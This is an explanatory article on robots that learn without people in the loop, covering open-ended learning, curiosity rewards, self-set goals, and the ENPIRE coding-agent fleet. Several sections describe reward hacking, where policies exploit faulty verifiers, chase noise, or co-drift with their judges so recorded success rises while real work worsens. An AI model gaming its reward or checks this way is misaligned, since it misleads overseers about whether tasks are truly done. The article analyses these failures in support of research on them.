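# Robots that learn without a human in the loop: open-ended learning, drift, oversight and creativity

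## What does it mean for a robot to learn without a human in the loop?

Robot learning is the branch of robotics in which a machine acquires a skill from data and practice, whereas older industrial robots repeat movements that an engineer programmed. People usually take part in every stage of that practice. For some decades, researchers have tried to give the robot more of the work, including choosing what to practise, judging its own attempts and changing its behaviour in response. The phrase "learning without a human in the loop" loosely describes the resulting arrangements, which differ greatly in what people still do.

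A robot arm learning to put a pin into a small hole has a *policy*, the learned rule that turns what it senses (camera images, joint angles) into what it does next. An *attempt* begins with the gripper holding the pin over the hole and ends when the pin goes in, the arm breaks a safety limit or time runs out. The attempt then earns a *reward*, the number that training is meant to increase. *ENPIRE* (Xiao, Xie and colleagues, 2026), a system in which AI coding agents run the practice of real robots, uses about the simplest possible reward for this task: 1 if the pin is fully in and stays there, 0 otherwise. Before the next attempt, somebody or something has to do a *reset*, which means pulling the pin out and returning the arm to its starting pose. In the *update*, which follows a batch of attempts, a training program adjusts the numbers inside the policy so that movements that led to reward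 become more likely.

Even a 1 or a 0 requires something to decide whether the pin is in. A *verifier* is any program, sensor test or model that makes this decision. The coding agents in ENPIRE wrote one that combines the camera's view of the pin tip with the depth of insertion and the force at the gripper. Other systems use a *reward model*, a trained model that scores the attempt, usually from video and a written instruction.

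### The jobs people do

In ordinary robot learning people do at least six jobs around this cycle, and for each of them engineers have found some mechanical substitute.

| Job | What a person does in the pin task | What can take over |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the task | Decides that the robot should insert pins | A program that generates goals |
| Demonstrating | Steers the arm through some good insertions | Trial and error, or data from earlier tasks |
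| Scoring attempts | Watches and marks success or failure | A verifier or a reward model |
| Resetting the scene | Pulls the pin out and repositions the arm | A scripted or learned reset routine |
| Guarding safety | Stands by to stop the arm or take control | Hard limits on motion that end the attempt |
| Accepting updates | Tries out the new policy, then keeps or discards it | Automatic tests on old and new tasks, with a return to the previous version |

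*HELP* (Zhai, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) was designed to reduce the human labour involved in robot learning, but it still needed two people for twelve robots. One sits at a remote-control station, takes over when a robot gets stuck and demonstrates the recovery. The other walks the floor, watches the robots, calls for takeovers and puts the objects back. *HELP* does automate the sorting of recordings. A model divides each attempt into stretches of progress, idling, failure and recovery, and training keeps the useful stretches.

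Other groups have removed different human jobs. Liu et al. (2026), in *One Demonstration Is Enough for Real-World Robotic Reinforcement Learning*, do without live correction because constant supervision tires people and costs money, which limits how long and how widely robots can train. A person still supplies the one demonstration. In *A Vision-Language-Action-Critic Model for Robotic Real-World Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a learned critic provides the reward, but operators still added demonstrations to the training data, put the robot and objects by hand into positions where the policy kept failing, and gave new demonstrations when it could not succeed from there. They intervened because the policy deteriorated quickly after a period of failed exploration, almost beyond recovery.

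In *Leveraging Human-In-The-Loop Demonstrations in Reinforcement Learning for Digital Twin-Driven Robot Flexibility* (2026), the operator only gives demonstrations, and only when a digital twin, a simulated copy of the robot and its surroundings, detects a failure. Nobody has to program, reset or supervise the robot during training. Demonstrating is still harder than it sounds. The one operator who took part, working in virtual reality, made 230 tries over 35 minutes to produce ten acceptable demonstrations of the complete movement. In ENPIRE, people set the task at the beginning, record a few minutes of labelled successes and failures, and assess the reset routine and verifier that the coding agents build. The robot then practises without them.

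So "no human in the loop" can refer to almost any subset of the rows in the table. Han, Luo and colleagues (2026) warn in their survey *Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* that removing one kind of human participation does not show that the others are absent, and that their costs grow differently as a fleet grows. This seems right, and it matters for claims about scale, because one demonstration may serve a thousand robots, while a person who resets scenes can serve only a limited number.

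Removing people also has drawbacks. According to *E2HiL* (2026), methods that do without resets or leave exploration to the robot often make training considerably longer, so they have not spread widely. According to the survey *Progress Reward Modeling for Robotic Learning* (2026), automation supplies far more scores than human judgement does, but ties them less firmly to what the task means. People who check a few of the automatic labels can still miss an error that the labelling program makes systematically.

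### Learning with no assigned task

In all of these systems a person still chose the task. The ambition to remove that job too comes from developmental robotics, which models robot learning on infant development. *A Definition of Open-Ended Learning for Goal-Conditioned Agents* (Sigaud, Baldassarre and colleagues, 2023) traces the idea to Alan Turing, who in 1950 compared making a machine intelligent to teaching a child. Around 2000 Juyang Weng and colleagues proposed robots that would develop through their own interaction with the world and learn tasks their programmers had not known in advance. In 2004 Andrew Barto, Satinder Singh and their co-workers proposed driving such learning with intrinsic motivation, a reward for learning or discovery itself. They took up work by Jürgen Schmidhuber from the early 1990s that had drawn little notice. The field has never needed robots to copy babies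 closely. *Physical AI*, a 2026 review, draws on infancy for mechanisms such as self-calibration and the reuse of old skills, without treating it as a timetable for robots to follow.

The phrase *open-ended learning* came out of this work and means continuing to acquire knowledge and skills without a fixed, assigned task. The term is popular but badly defined. Sigaud and colleagues point to more than 200 machine-learning papers that used it in 2022, but found very few attempts to define it. Most of the confusion comes from three related terms.

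In *continual learning*, the learner never stops adjusting. A robot that retunes its grip each time the workshop turns from dry to humid and back learns continually, but it may alternate between two policies forever and acquire nothing new. In *lifelong learning*, the robot keeps its old skills while it picks up others, which neural networks often fail to do. *Curriculum learning* orders the tasks a robot practises so that each prepares it for the next, and the sequence can end.

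An open-ended learner does not have to set its own goals. Sigaud and colleagues treat the two properties as separate, since an endless stream of goals can also come from outside the agent. An agent that sets its own goals is *autotelic*, and one whose goal-setting other agents can influence by instruction or example is *teachable*. An autotelic robot may keep drawing its goals from the same short list, so taking the person out of the choice of task does not make a robot's learning open-ended.

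### Explore first, face the test later

There is no obvious way to score a learner that has no task. A common solution is to split its training into two phases. *REAL-X* (Cartoni, Montella and colleagues, 2020) does this with a simulated arm, a gripper, a camera and a table that holds up to three objects (a cube, a tomato can and a mustard bottle). In the first, "intrinsic" phase, the robot has 15 million time steps, or 20.8 hours of simulated time, to interact with the objects, and it receives no rewards, tasks or goals. In the hardest version, it is not even told what an object is. This creates a circular problem, because the robot has to handle things to make sense of them but can't handle them without already making some sense of them.

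The second, "extrinsic" phase consists of 50 tasks that the robot has never met. The experimenters show it an arrangement of the objects, move them, and give it 50 seconds to restore the arrangement. An object exactly in place earns one point, and the score falls off with distance, to half a point at 5 centimetres and a quarter at 10. The robot may go on learning during the test, but 50 seconds is too short for that to help much, so the score mostly measures what free exploration taught it. The objective is

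$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{g \sim \tau}\big[R(g,\theta)\big], \qquad \theta^* = \arg\max_{\theta} J(\theta)$$

Here θ stands for the adjustable numbers in the policy, g for a goal, and τ for the distribution of tasks that somebody could pose in this environment. R(g,θ) is the expected total reward for a robot with the numbers θ when it pursues g, and J(θ) is the average of that reward over goals drawn from τ. The aim is to find θ*, the numbers for which this average is highest.

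The robot has to settle θ in the first phase, before it has seen any g, so it cannot compute the quantity it is supposed to maximise. It has to train instead on a *self-generated training signal*, which is a goal, reward, success label or data selection that the learning system produces for itself. This substitute may work because the physics and the objects stay the same in both phases, though nothing else does. The objects matter because twenty hours of practice with a mustard bottle, for example, would prepare the robot poorly for folding towels.

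*Intrinsic motivations and open-ended learning* (2019) likens the two phases to childhood and adulthood, but adds that they often overlap in practice, since a robot can learn how an object behaves while doing a job for its user. Most deployments would therefore separate the phases less clearly than the formulation does. The formulation still isolates the central problem, which is that people will judge the robot by something other than what it practises for.

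### Novel, and still learnable

A test with 50 tasks and three objects does not show whether the learning would ever stop. To describe learning that never stops, Sigaud and colleagues call a process open-ended for an observer if, however long it has run, it will later produce something the observer regards as new. They concede that this definition admits trivial cases, such as a machine that sets itself the goal of counting to ever higher numbers, if the observer is undemanding.

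Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024), in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*, tighten the idea with a second condition. Their observer watches a system produce a series of "artifacts", which can be designs, research papers or, for a robot, successive skills. From the artifacts up to time t the observer builds a statistical model and uses it to predict a later one, number T. Write ℓ(t,T) for the error of that prediction. The system counts as open-ended for this observer if and only if both of these hold:

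- **Novelty.** For any t and any later artifact T, there is a still later artifact T′ that the observer's model from time t predicts worse: E[ℓ(t,T′)] > E[ℓ(t,T)].
- **Learnability.** For any artifact T, having seen more of the history beforehand makes the prediction better: E[ℓ(t′,T)] < E[ℓ(t,T)] whenever t < t′ < T.

The definition excludes television static, even though each frame differs from every earlier one and would pass a crude test for newness. An observer can learn the statistics of the static, namely that every pixel is equally likely to take any value. After that, a frame an hour from now is exactly as hard to predict as the next one, so the static fails on novelty. Taken literally, the learnability condition then fails too, because nothing is left to learn. Hughes and colleagues contrast this with a noisy television that somebody keeps switching to arbitrary, unrelated channels.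 The surprises continue, but the channels already seen don't help the observer predict the next one, so the system fails on learnability.

Both conditions depend on the observer, so the same machine can be open-ended for one observer and not for another. Hughes and colleagues give the example of a system that designs aircraft. A mouse might find the designs novel but couldn't learn from them, a student of aerospace engineering would find them both novel and instructive, and an alien with vast knowledge of flight could understand them all but wouldn't be surprised by any. Open-endedness also depends on how long the system is observed. AdA, an agent that Google DeepMind trained on a huge range of tasks in a simulated world, kept producing new abilities for about a month of training and then began to level off. Hughes and colleagues describe this as open-endedness with a horizon of one month.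 A robot confined to one room with three objects would presumably level off too.

Neither condition requires the artifacts to be useful or safe. The choice of error measure reflects what the observer finds interesting, because it sets which features of the artifacts the observer tries to predict. A robot that directs its own learning makes part of this choice itself. Hughes and colleagues use the term "proxy observer" for an observer within the system whose feedback steers the system. A proxy observer can favour artifacts that no person finds interesting.

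### Learner, improver and drift

Moving judgement inside the machine makes it necessary to separate two parts of the system. The *learner* is what acts: the policy, together with any memory and stored skills. The *improver* is the procedure that collects data, scores it and updates the learner. Han and colleagues explain the difference with a robot that learns to grasp. If it updates its grasping policy from failed attempts, the learner changes. If the system also notices that its data contain too few cases of objects slipping, revises how it samples or scores experience, and uses the revised procedure in later training, the improver has changed. They write the two steps as

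$$x_{t+1} = U_{\varphi_t}(x_t, D_t), \qquad \varphi_{t+1} = R(\varphi_t, x_t, D_t)$$

where x is the learner, φ the improver and D the experience available in round t. The first equation is ordinary training: the current improver turns the old learner and the new data into a new learner. The second describes the revision of the improver itself (R is here the revising operation, and no longer a reward). In most robot learning the second step does nothing, and φ stays the same from round to round.

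Whether a component belongs to the learner or the improver depends on how it is used. A world model, which predicts the consequences of actions, is part of the learner when the robot plans with it and part of the improver when it generates training data. Most of the human jobs in the table belong to the improver, because demonstrating, scoring and approving updates are part of the procedure that produces the policy. When one of those jobs is automated, the machine carries out that part of the procedure. Whether it may also change that part is a separate decision. In ENPIRE, the coding agents can rewrite the training code, but the verifier and the reset routine stay fixed once the setup is complete.

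*Drift* is a growing gap between what the training signal rewards and what people want. It can happen while the signal stays fixed, because the policy learns behaviour that the signal wrongly rewards. For example, if a verifier checks only the camera image and gives a 1 whenever the pin lines up with the hole, the policy learns to leave pins half inserted. Researchers call it *reward hacking* when a policy earns a high reward without achieving what the reward was meant to measure. Drift can also happen because the signal changes. For example, a reward model that keeps retraining on the robot's own attempts gradually starts to score half-inserted pins as successes, and the policy is then rewarded for producing them.

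Han and colleagues give reasons to take both forms seriously in physical machines. In assembly work, a part can look aligned but not be deep enough, and a policy trained inside a learned simulator may exploit the situations that the simulator gets wrong. When the policy and the judge learn together, they can agree more often while physical validity falls, so the success rate the robot records goes up as its work gets worse. Keeping the verifier fixed, as Xiao and colleagues do, prevents the signal from changing but doesn't stop a policy from finding the places where the verifier is wrong. Preventing that depends on what the verifier measures, which is a reason to check depth and force as well as the picture.

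## How can a robot set its own goals and reward itself?

Even a robot with no assigned task needs a reward, because its training program has to make some movements more likely than others. With intrinsic motivation, the robot can calculate this reward from its own experience. Most formulas for it reward novelty, surprise or growth in competence.

*Novelty* is highest in situations that the robot has seldom met. If N(s) is the number of visits to situation s, counting the present one, a common reward is

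$$r = \frac{1}{\sqrt{N(s)}}$$

The robot's reward for the tenth visit is then about a third of its reward for the first. Counting works poorly with cameras because two images are almost never identical. Some systems instead measure how different a new image is from the most similar one in memory.

*Surprise* is the error of the robot's world model in predicting the next observation:

$$r_t = e_t = \lVert \hat{o}_{t+1} - o_{t+1} \rVert$$

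Here ô is the predicted observation and o is the actual one. *Curiosity-Critic* (Bhaskara and Wang, 2026) traces this reward to a 1991 paper by Jürgen Schmidhuber.

*Growth in competence* is improvement at something. If C(g) is the share of recent attempts at goal g that succeed, the reward is the rise in that share over the last k rounds:

$$r_t = C_t(g) - C_{t-k}(g)$$

The robot gets no reward for a goal it always reaches or never reaches. The same idea applies to prediction, where the reward is the fall in error over k rounds, e(t−k) − e(t). Researchers call both versions *learning progress*. Schmidhuber also proposed the prediction version in 1991 and later made it part of a theory of creativity.

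### The noisy television

Suppose a robot can choose among three activities and measures its prediction error in each over three rounds.

| Activity | Error in rounds 1, 2 and 3 | Round 3 reward for error | Round 3 reward for the fall in error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moving its arm through empty air | 0.02, 0.02, 0.02 | 0.02 | 0 |
| Pushing a block | 0.50, 0.40, 0.32 | 0.32 | 0.08 |
| Watching static on a screen | 0.50, 0.50, 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |

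If the reward is the error itself, the block and the static give the same reward in round 1. As the robot gets better at predicting the block, its reward from the block falls, and by round 3 the static gives more. If the reward is the fall in error, the block gives 0.10 in round 2 and 0.08 in round 3, while the other activities give nothing. Once the error for the block stops falling, the block gives no reward either, and the robot has a reason to try something else.

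Researchers call the attraction of static the *noisy television problem*. *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (2018) tested it with software agents in a simulated maze, where one action switched a television to a random channel. The television drastically slowed learning, although some agents eventually learned to reach the maze's reward consistently.

A physical robot can fall into the same trap without a television. *Intrinsic Motivation Systems for Autonomous Mental Development* (Oudeyer, Kaplan and Hafner, 2007) describes a robot that keeps running fast into a wall. The bounce obeys ordinary mechanics, but the robot can't predict it without perfect knowledge of its own body and the wall, so the collisions stay surprising. The paper notes that this can be dangerous. *BAMDP Shaping* (2024) describes television watching as reward hacking, which fits because the designers meant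 to use prediction error as a proxy for information still to be gained. A robot's behaviour can drift in this way even when its reward signal is fixed and neither its camera nor its verifier is faulty.

Several methods still reward prediction error but try to exclude the error caused by noise. One predicts only those features of the scene that the agent can influence, so that static across the room no longer adds to the reward. *How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (2021) notes that this fails when the agent holds the remote control, because its own button presses then cause the noise. Another method, random network distillation, trains a model to predict the output of a fixed, randomly initialised network instead of the next observation, so that the error mostly reflects how familiar a situation is. But novelty rewards can also draw agents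 to noise. In *Beyond Surprise* (2023), agents that could call up fresh white noise at any time got their highest intrinsic rewards from doing so.

### Where learning progress fails

Measuring progress is harder than the table suggests, because real error readings fluctuate. If the error on static varies between 0.44 and 0.56, two successive readings can show a fall of 0.12, which is more than the block ever produced. These false gains cancel out over many readings, but the robot has to choose its next action before then.

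Bhaskara and Wang show how much this can matter in a simulated grid of 900 cells. Half of the cells always show the agent the same pattern of 200 black or white pixels, and the other half show a random pattern on every visit. They trained a world model for 35,000 steps under different rewards and measured its error on the learnable half. An agent that moved at random ended with an error of 2.35. Rewarding the model's error gave 7.11, about what a model would get by guessing mid-grey for every pixel, because the agent spent almost all its time among the random cells. Rewarding the fall in error after a single training step gave 2.94, much better but still worse than moving at random. Their own method reached 1.86. It trains a second network to estimate how much error will remain in each cell after learning, and rewards only the error above that estimate.

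Random movement competes well with progress rewards in an open grid, because it soon reaches the learnable half. Progress rewards do better in larger worlds, provided that they average over many readings. In *Beyond Noisy-TVs* (Hou, An and Du, 2025), a separate network learns the average error of the previous version of the world model, and the reward is that average minus the current error. The paper tests this reward on a simulated car in a valley, with and without an extra control that replaces the car's observations with noise. The noise reduced the share of situations that the agent explored from 76.5% to 67.0%, while the share for a method that rewards disagreement among several models fell from 91.2% to 61.0%. Without noise, four of the six rival methods explored more than the paper's method did. Averaging therefore seems to reduce exploration in noise-free environments, though robots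 seldom work in them.

A progress reward can also lead a robot to neglect skills that it learns slowly. A skill whose error falls by 0.001 per round looks like random noise unless the robot practises it for a very long time, and the reward gives it no reason to do that. Some skills also get worse before they get better. In a simulation by Oudeyer and colleagues, a wheeled robot could emit sounds at different pitches near a toy. One range of pitches made the toy jump to the robot, another made it move at random, and a third held it still, so that its distance depended on how the robot drove. The robot at first lumped the last two ranges together, and its error on them rose. It separated them only because it still took some random actions, which supplied the missing examples. If it had strictly followed its progress reward, it might never have gone back to them. Once it had separated them,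 it left the random range alone and practised driving, which it learned about 2.6 times as fast over 100 repetitions as a robot that always acted at random.

Forgetting creates another loophole. Suppose the robot has mastered the block, with an error of 0.02, and the error climbs to 0.30 while it practises something else. When it returns to the block, it earns a total reward of 0.28 for getting back to where it was. It lost no reward when the error rose, because the reward covers only the current activity. Bhaskara and Wang make this criticism of both of Schmidhuber's 1991 formulas. Refreshing a lost skill is sensible, but a robot could forget and relearn the same few skills indefinitely and record steady progress. Oudeyer and colleagues reduce the risk by giving each kind of situation its own small predictor, so that learning about one doesn't overwrite another.

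### The robot dog on the play mat

The same group tested learning progress on a physical robot. They put an AIBO, Sony's robot dog, on a baby's play mat with toys that it could bite, bash or only look at. It couldn't walk, but it could turn its head, bash with a leg, and crouch to bite. Five numbers set the details of each action, such as the angle of a bash or the depth of a crouch. Three yes-or-no sensors detected whether an object was in view, whether something was in its mouth, and whether something in front of it was swinging.

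The robot had to predict the three readings that would follow an action. It sorted its experience into regions of similar situations, kept a smoothed record of its errors in each, and usually chose the action whose region had shown the fastest recent improvement. An action took about a second and an experiment nearly a day. In the run that Oudeyer and colleagues describe in detail, the robot's behaviour changed as follows:

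1. It acted at random and rarely touched anything.
2. It stopped biting and bashing, and only moved its head.
3. It bit in all directions, whether or not a toy was there.
4. It bashed in all directions.
5. It looked back and forth around one of the toys.
6. It bit the toy that it could bite, often successfully.
7. It bashed the toy that it could bash.

Nobody had programmed this order or rewarded the robot for a successful bite. To see how typical the order was, the group trained a model of the play mat on several thousand of the robot's recorded actions and ran 200 experiments inside the model. Every simulated robot went through a period of regular successful biting, and 78% went through a period of regular successful bashing. In 34% of runs, the robot followed the full progression, starting with looking and going through aimless biting before successful biting and aimless bashing before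 successful bashing. In some runs, successful bashing came before any other focused activity.

The experiment is good evidence that a progress reward can produce an ordered curriculum in a real machine, but weaker evidence for open-ended learning. Looking takes two of the five numbers, biting three and bashing four, so the order in which behaviours appeared largely followed the size of the search that the designers had built into each. Biting and bashing were ready-made movements, and the toys carried visual tags that made them easy to detect. Everything on the mat settled back to its resting state between actions, so the robot needed no resets and did not have to plan more than one step ahead. Nobody gave the robot a task afterwards, so the experiment could not show whether its skills were useful.

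### How an outcome becomes a goal

To be useful later, a robot must be able to bring about a particular state on request, which requires goals. Robohub's *Future robots will learn through curiosity and self-generated goals* (2016) defines a goal as an internal representation of a state or event that the robot can call up when it is absent, and that then guides the robot's attention, actions and learning.

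The simplest way for a robot to get goals is to reuse the results of its own random movements. Suppose its arm swings at random and knocks a tomato can across the table. The robot stores the movement and the camera images from before and after it. A network called an autoencoder compresses each image into a short list of numbers that keeps most of what distinguishes that image from the others. The "after" image can then serve as a goal that the robot can reach from at least one starting point. Some systems also generate new images from the compressed numbers and use those as goals. This adds variety, but some of the new images may show arrangements that the arm cannot produce.

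Next the robot has to select. *MAGELLAN* (2025) lists the usual criteria as intermediate difficulty, novelty or uncertainty, and learning progress. Difficulty is expensive to measure on a real machine, because the robot has to attempt each goal several times to estimate its chances. It then practises the chosen goal and rewards itself for getting close to it:

$$r_t = -\lVert z_t - z_g \rVert$$

where z_t describes the present image and z_g the goal. No person has to score the attempt. Even a failed attempt ends in some arrangement, which can go into the store as another goal.

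However, the reward's accuracy depends on how well the compression preserves real distances. Cartoni and colleagues compared distances between compressed images with real distances between object positions in their simulated robot, REAL-X. The rank correlation was 0.94 for pairs between 1 and 20 centimetres apart, but 0.75 over all distances. Such a measure can reward a robot as if it were closer to a goal than it is, a weakness shared by learned reward models.

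Even if a robot gets good at the goals it sets itself, it may not be prepared for the tasks people give it. Santucci, Oudeyer and colleagues (2020) write in *Intrinsically Motivated Open-Ended Learning in Autonomous Robots* that a central open problem is how a robot should generate goals so that the skills it learns help with tasks it has not yet seen. They add that skills tend to interfere with one another when a robot learns many tasks in sequence.

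### How well free exploration prepares a robot

The REAL competition tests how well a robot's free play prepares it for 50 unfamiliar tasks. Nobody puts the objects back during free play, so each push changes the starting point for the next. In *REAL-2019*, Cartoni, Mannella and colleagues (2020) report that the first edition attracted 75 subscribers but had only six finalists, and conclude that it was very hard. Even the best entry listed in AIcrowd's *NeurIPS 2019* scored only 0.235 overall, made up of 0.352 for objects flat on the table, 0.330 when the shelf was also in use, and 0.021 when objects could be in any orientation and touch one another.

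REAL-X removes the robot's advantages one at a time, which shows where the difficulty lies. In its free phase, the robot performs up to 15,000 actions and stores what each one changed, but it doesn't practise goals of its own. When the test begins, it searches the store for a chain of up to ten actions that leads from the current arrangement to the requested one. It rarely finds an exact match, so it loosens its standard for treating two states as the same until it finds a chain. With one object, the highest possible score is 1.

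| What the robot had | Random actions | REAL-X | REAL-X with a curiosity mechanism |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact object position, ready-made push | 0.021 | 0.216 | not tested |
| Camera images, ready-made push | 0.021 | 0.222 | 0.234 |
| Camera images, direct control of the joints | 0.038 | 0.139 | 0.149 |

These scores are far above chance but still well short of competence. If the object always ended up equally far from its target, a score of 0.234 would correspond to a miss of about 10 centimetres, and 0.149 to about 14. With two objects and the ready-made push, REAL-X scored 0.095, compared with 0.060 for random actions, even though the maximum score had doubled.

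The robot did as well from camera images as from exact positions, so poor vision does not explain the results. A shortage of practice does not explain them either, since most of the performance came from the first 2,000 actions and it levelled off after about 8,000. The robot's curiosity mechanism, a network that predicts whether a planned action will change anything, let it skip actions that would probably miss the object. This raised the share of actions that moved the object from about one in six to about half, but barely raised the scores. The robot kept discovering more pushes. With direct control of its joints, it learned to knock an object off the shelf but never found a way to put one there. Cartoni and colleagues conclude that exploration should target the kinds of action the planner lacks instead of collecting more of the same.

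The competition ran at least twice more, and its third edition ended in June 2022, according to ICDL's *REAL Competition*. These scores all come from a simulated arm and fairly simple learning methods, so they are weak evidence of what current robots could do after a similar period of play. But they show that a robot can increase its intrinsic reward, and even its count of useful-looking events, while barely improving at the tasks people later set.

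### Letting a language model propose the tasks

A robot rewarded for learning progress could also spend years on nearly identical tasks, such as pushing a block 10, 11 and then 12 centimetres, because it can make progress on each one. To exclude such tasks, the system needs a way to judge which tasks are worth learning, and nobody has a formula for that.

*OMNI* (Zhang, Lehman and colleagues, 2023) uses a language model to help choose an agent's tasks. The system first finds the tasks on which the agent is making progress. It then gives the model a list of what the agent can already do and asks which of the remaining tasks would be interesting. The agents were software characters in simulated worlds, and they learned more with both filters than with learning progress alone. The reasoning is that training on a large amount of human writing gives language models some sense of what people find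 worth doing.

*OMNI* still selected from tasks within an existing world. *OMNI-EPIC* (Faldor, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) has the language model write new tasks for simulated robots. The model looks at an archive of earlier tasks, including some that the robot failed, and describes a new one that should be interesting and neither too easy nor too hard. It then writes code to create the simulated scene and check for success. In a separate call, a model compares the new task with similar ones in the archive and discards it if it adds too little. The robot trains on the tasks that remain, and the outcomes go into the archive. This automates the choice of task, the scoring and, because the scene is simulated, the reset. However, because language models write the task, judge whether it is interesting and define success, a misconception that they share could pass through all three steps.

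*MAGELLAN* addresses the narrower problem of estimating progress when there are too many goals to try. It trains a language-model agent to predict its own learning progress on goals expressed in words, and to extend those predictions to similar goals it has never attempted. In a simulated world called Little-Zoo, the agent mastered every goal, while earlier methods failed unless experts had supplied extensive knowledge. Avoiding unnecessary attempts would matter more for a physical robot, because each attempt takes time and wears out parts. *MAGELLAN* does not address whether people would want the agent to learn a particular goal. Even ENPIRE, which runs on real hardware, still leaves the choice of task to people.

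With *OMNI* and its successor, a robot's idea of "interesting" comes from the people who wrote the model's training text and from the company that later tuned the model. That is a broader source than one engineer's list of tasks, but it is an average over what people write about, which differs from what they need done. Much useful housework is repetitive and would look dull compared with an archive of earlier tasks.

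Robots without a language model also inherit preferences from their designers. REAL-X deletes everything that never moves from its camera images, because its designers assumed that a robot should focus on what it can change. The robot dog could take an interest only in events that its three sensors registered. Oudeyer and colleagues point out that which activities offer learning progress depends on the robot's body, learning method and history as well as its surroundings. Two robots in the same kitchen could therefore choose to practise different things, and neither would take the owner's preferences into account. The purpose framework in *The Autonomy-Alignment Problem in Open-Ended Learning Robots* (2024) is one attempt to include those preferences. Without something similar, a kitchen robot might well practise stacking wine glasses in a home where nobody wants it to touch them, because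 the task is learnable, new to the robot and a reasonable suggestion from a language model.

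## How far can robots now improve without people?

The robots that have improved most on real hardware practise tasks that people give them. They score their own attempts and update themselves, sometimes for hours. In 2026, developers reported success rates above 90% on real robots for at least two such systems, but the two rates measure different things, and people still did part of the work in both cases.

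### How ENPIRE works

The most complete example is ENPIRE, the system from the pin example. Xiao and colleagues at NVIDIA, Carnegie Mellon University and the University of California, Berkeley, published it in June 2026. Its coding agents are language models that write and run programs. The agents worked on four robot tasks: pushing a T-shaped block to a marked position and angle without gripping it (Push-T), inserting pins into holes 4 millimetres wide, seating a graphics card in a thin slot on a motherboard, and cutting the tail off a zip tie with scissors.

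In the first stage, people and agents build the environment where the robot will practise unattended, including motion limits, a verifier and a reset routine. For the zip-tie verifier, people set targets for accuracy and speed. The agent could study its errors on a set of labelled recordings but could not train on them or alter the scoring. Its final verifier uses two cameras to check that the strap passes through the head of the tie, because a single view can produce false positives. The verifier returns a result within 150 milliseconds.

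The agent also writes the reset routine, using ready-made tools that find objects, plan collision-free movements and measure grip. For delicate tasks, the routine takes the robot straight to the start of the hardest part. In the pin task, it picks up the pin and holds it over the hole, so the policy practises only the insertion. This saves robot time, but the learned skill covers less than the task's name suggests.

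Once people have accepted the environment, its code stays fixed and the second stage begins. Each agent receives a task description, a program for training policies, one robot, and instructions to reach 100% success over 50 consecutive attempts. The agent reads research papers, changes the training program, runs the robot, and reviews the recordings to decide what to change next. It can have the policy imitate demonstrations, learn by trial and error, or follow control rules that the agent writes. It has unrestricted internet access, and nobody approves its individual commands.

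The full fleet has eight identical stations, each with two arms, a computer and its own agent. The agents share their code and copy changes that work. In one run on the pin task, they tried at least 76 ideas, and a few produced most of the progress. The best idea, a training term that keeps the policy close to demonstrated behaviour, raised the success rate by 10.8 percentage points. Changing the number of examples in each training step raised it by 0.9 points.

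Xiao and colleagues report that agents developed policies with a 99% success rate on Push-T, pin insertion and zip-tie cutting. Using eight robots instead of one cut the time to reach a top score on Push-T from about five hours to two, and the time to reach near-perfect pin insertion from more than an hour and a half to about 40 minutes. Learning was therefore only about two and a half times as fast with eight times as many robots. As the fleet grew, each agent spent more time summarising the other agents' work and less time running its robot. The language models also processed more text per robot.

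The agents did worse when they could not fall back on a trained policy. In an early experiment, Xiao and colleagues had three coding agents solve Push-T by writing control programs alone. All three succeeded in simulation, and two, Claude Code and Codex, reached 95% within about two hours. On the real robot, two of the three failed. Xiao and colleagues blame friction, the robot's dynamics and the movement of the block, which all vary between trials. In later tasks they encouraged the agents to combine hand-written rules with learned policies. The agents used models from the first half of 2026, so the result is better evidence of the gap between simulation and reality than of what coding agents can do now.

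People still have to set up the environment, though only once for the whole fleet. The paper's acknowledgements also list five people who operated the fleet.

### What the 99% measures

ENPIRE counts an attempt as a success if the robot completes the task within a fixed number of retries, in this case eight. Suppose that the tries were independent and that each succeeded with probability *p*. For *n* tries to give 99%,

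$$1-(1-p)^n = 0.99$$

With eight tries in all, *p* is about 0.44. If "eight retries" means eight more after the first, *p* is about 0.40. A robot that fails on more than half of its tries could therefore score 99%.

Xiao and colleagues stress that the tries are not independent, because the robot responds to its earlier failures. They argue that recovery matters as much as precision in delicate work. This is reasonable, since a robot that nudges a pin around until it drops in is useful.

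Even so, dependence between the tries does not turn the 99% into a measure of precision. Let *p*ₖ be the chance that try *k* succeeds when all the earlier ones have failed. For eight tries, a 99% score means that

$$(1-p_1)(1-p_2)\cdots(1-p_8) = 0.01$$

whether or not the robot learns from its misses. A robot that succeeds 90% of the time on its first try and 28% on each later one would satisfy this. So would a robot that succeeds 20% of the time at first and 47% afterwards. The first is precise but recovers poorly, and the second is clumsy but persistent. For pins, the difference is mostly one of speed. For a part that a single bad try can ruin, only the first-try rate matters, and the headline figure does not reveal it.

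The target of 50 consecutive successes is also less strict than it sounds. A policy with a true success rate of 95% would succeed on all 50 attempts about 8% of the time, and an agent that keeps testing gets many chances to pass. Passing is good evidence of a high success rate but weak evidence of a perfect one.

### Practising on mistakes

Several other groups have improved robots by starting from a *vision-language-action model*, a large policy that turns camera images and a written instruction into movements. RECAP, published by the company Physical Intelligence in 2025, trains such a model on demonstrations, the robot's own attempts and corrections from experts. According to Han and colleagues, a value model estimates how promising each situation is, and training favours the actions that improved the situation.

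In *Learning from Failure*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) reran RECAP without the expert corrections. Success over five household tasks rose from 41.3% to 61.3%. They say the improvement was limited because failed attempts mainly teach a policy what to avoid, without showing it a better action.

A method called DGAC tries to generate better actions for the moments in a robot's failed attempts. For each such moment, it finds a similar one in a successful attempt and uses it to steer the policy towards several alternative actions. A world model predicts the result of each action, a value model scores the predictions, and the highest-scoring action becomes a training example. The models first learned from about a million video samples of people handling objects. After two rounds of 20 attempts per task, average success over seven tasks and two kinds of robot rose from 40% to 81%. Each of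 the five main tasks had only 15 test trials per policy, so the average is more reliable than the result for any one task.

Chen and colleagues also tested the corrections directly. They put the robot back into 30 states from which it had failed and had it carry out a correction. The highest-scoring correction led to recovery in 19 cases, the middle one in 10 and the lowest in 1, so the ranking helped predict which corrections would work. The method depends on this ranking. Training on randomly chosen alternatives instead gave a success rate of 52.0% on the five main tasks, which was worse than training with no corrections (62.7%) or using the full method (85.3%). About 7% of the corrections used in training passed the checks even though the scene was already beyond rescue.

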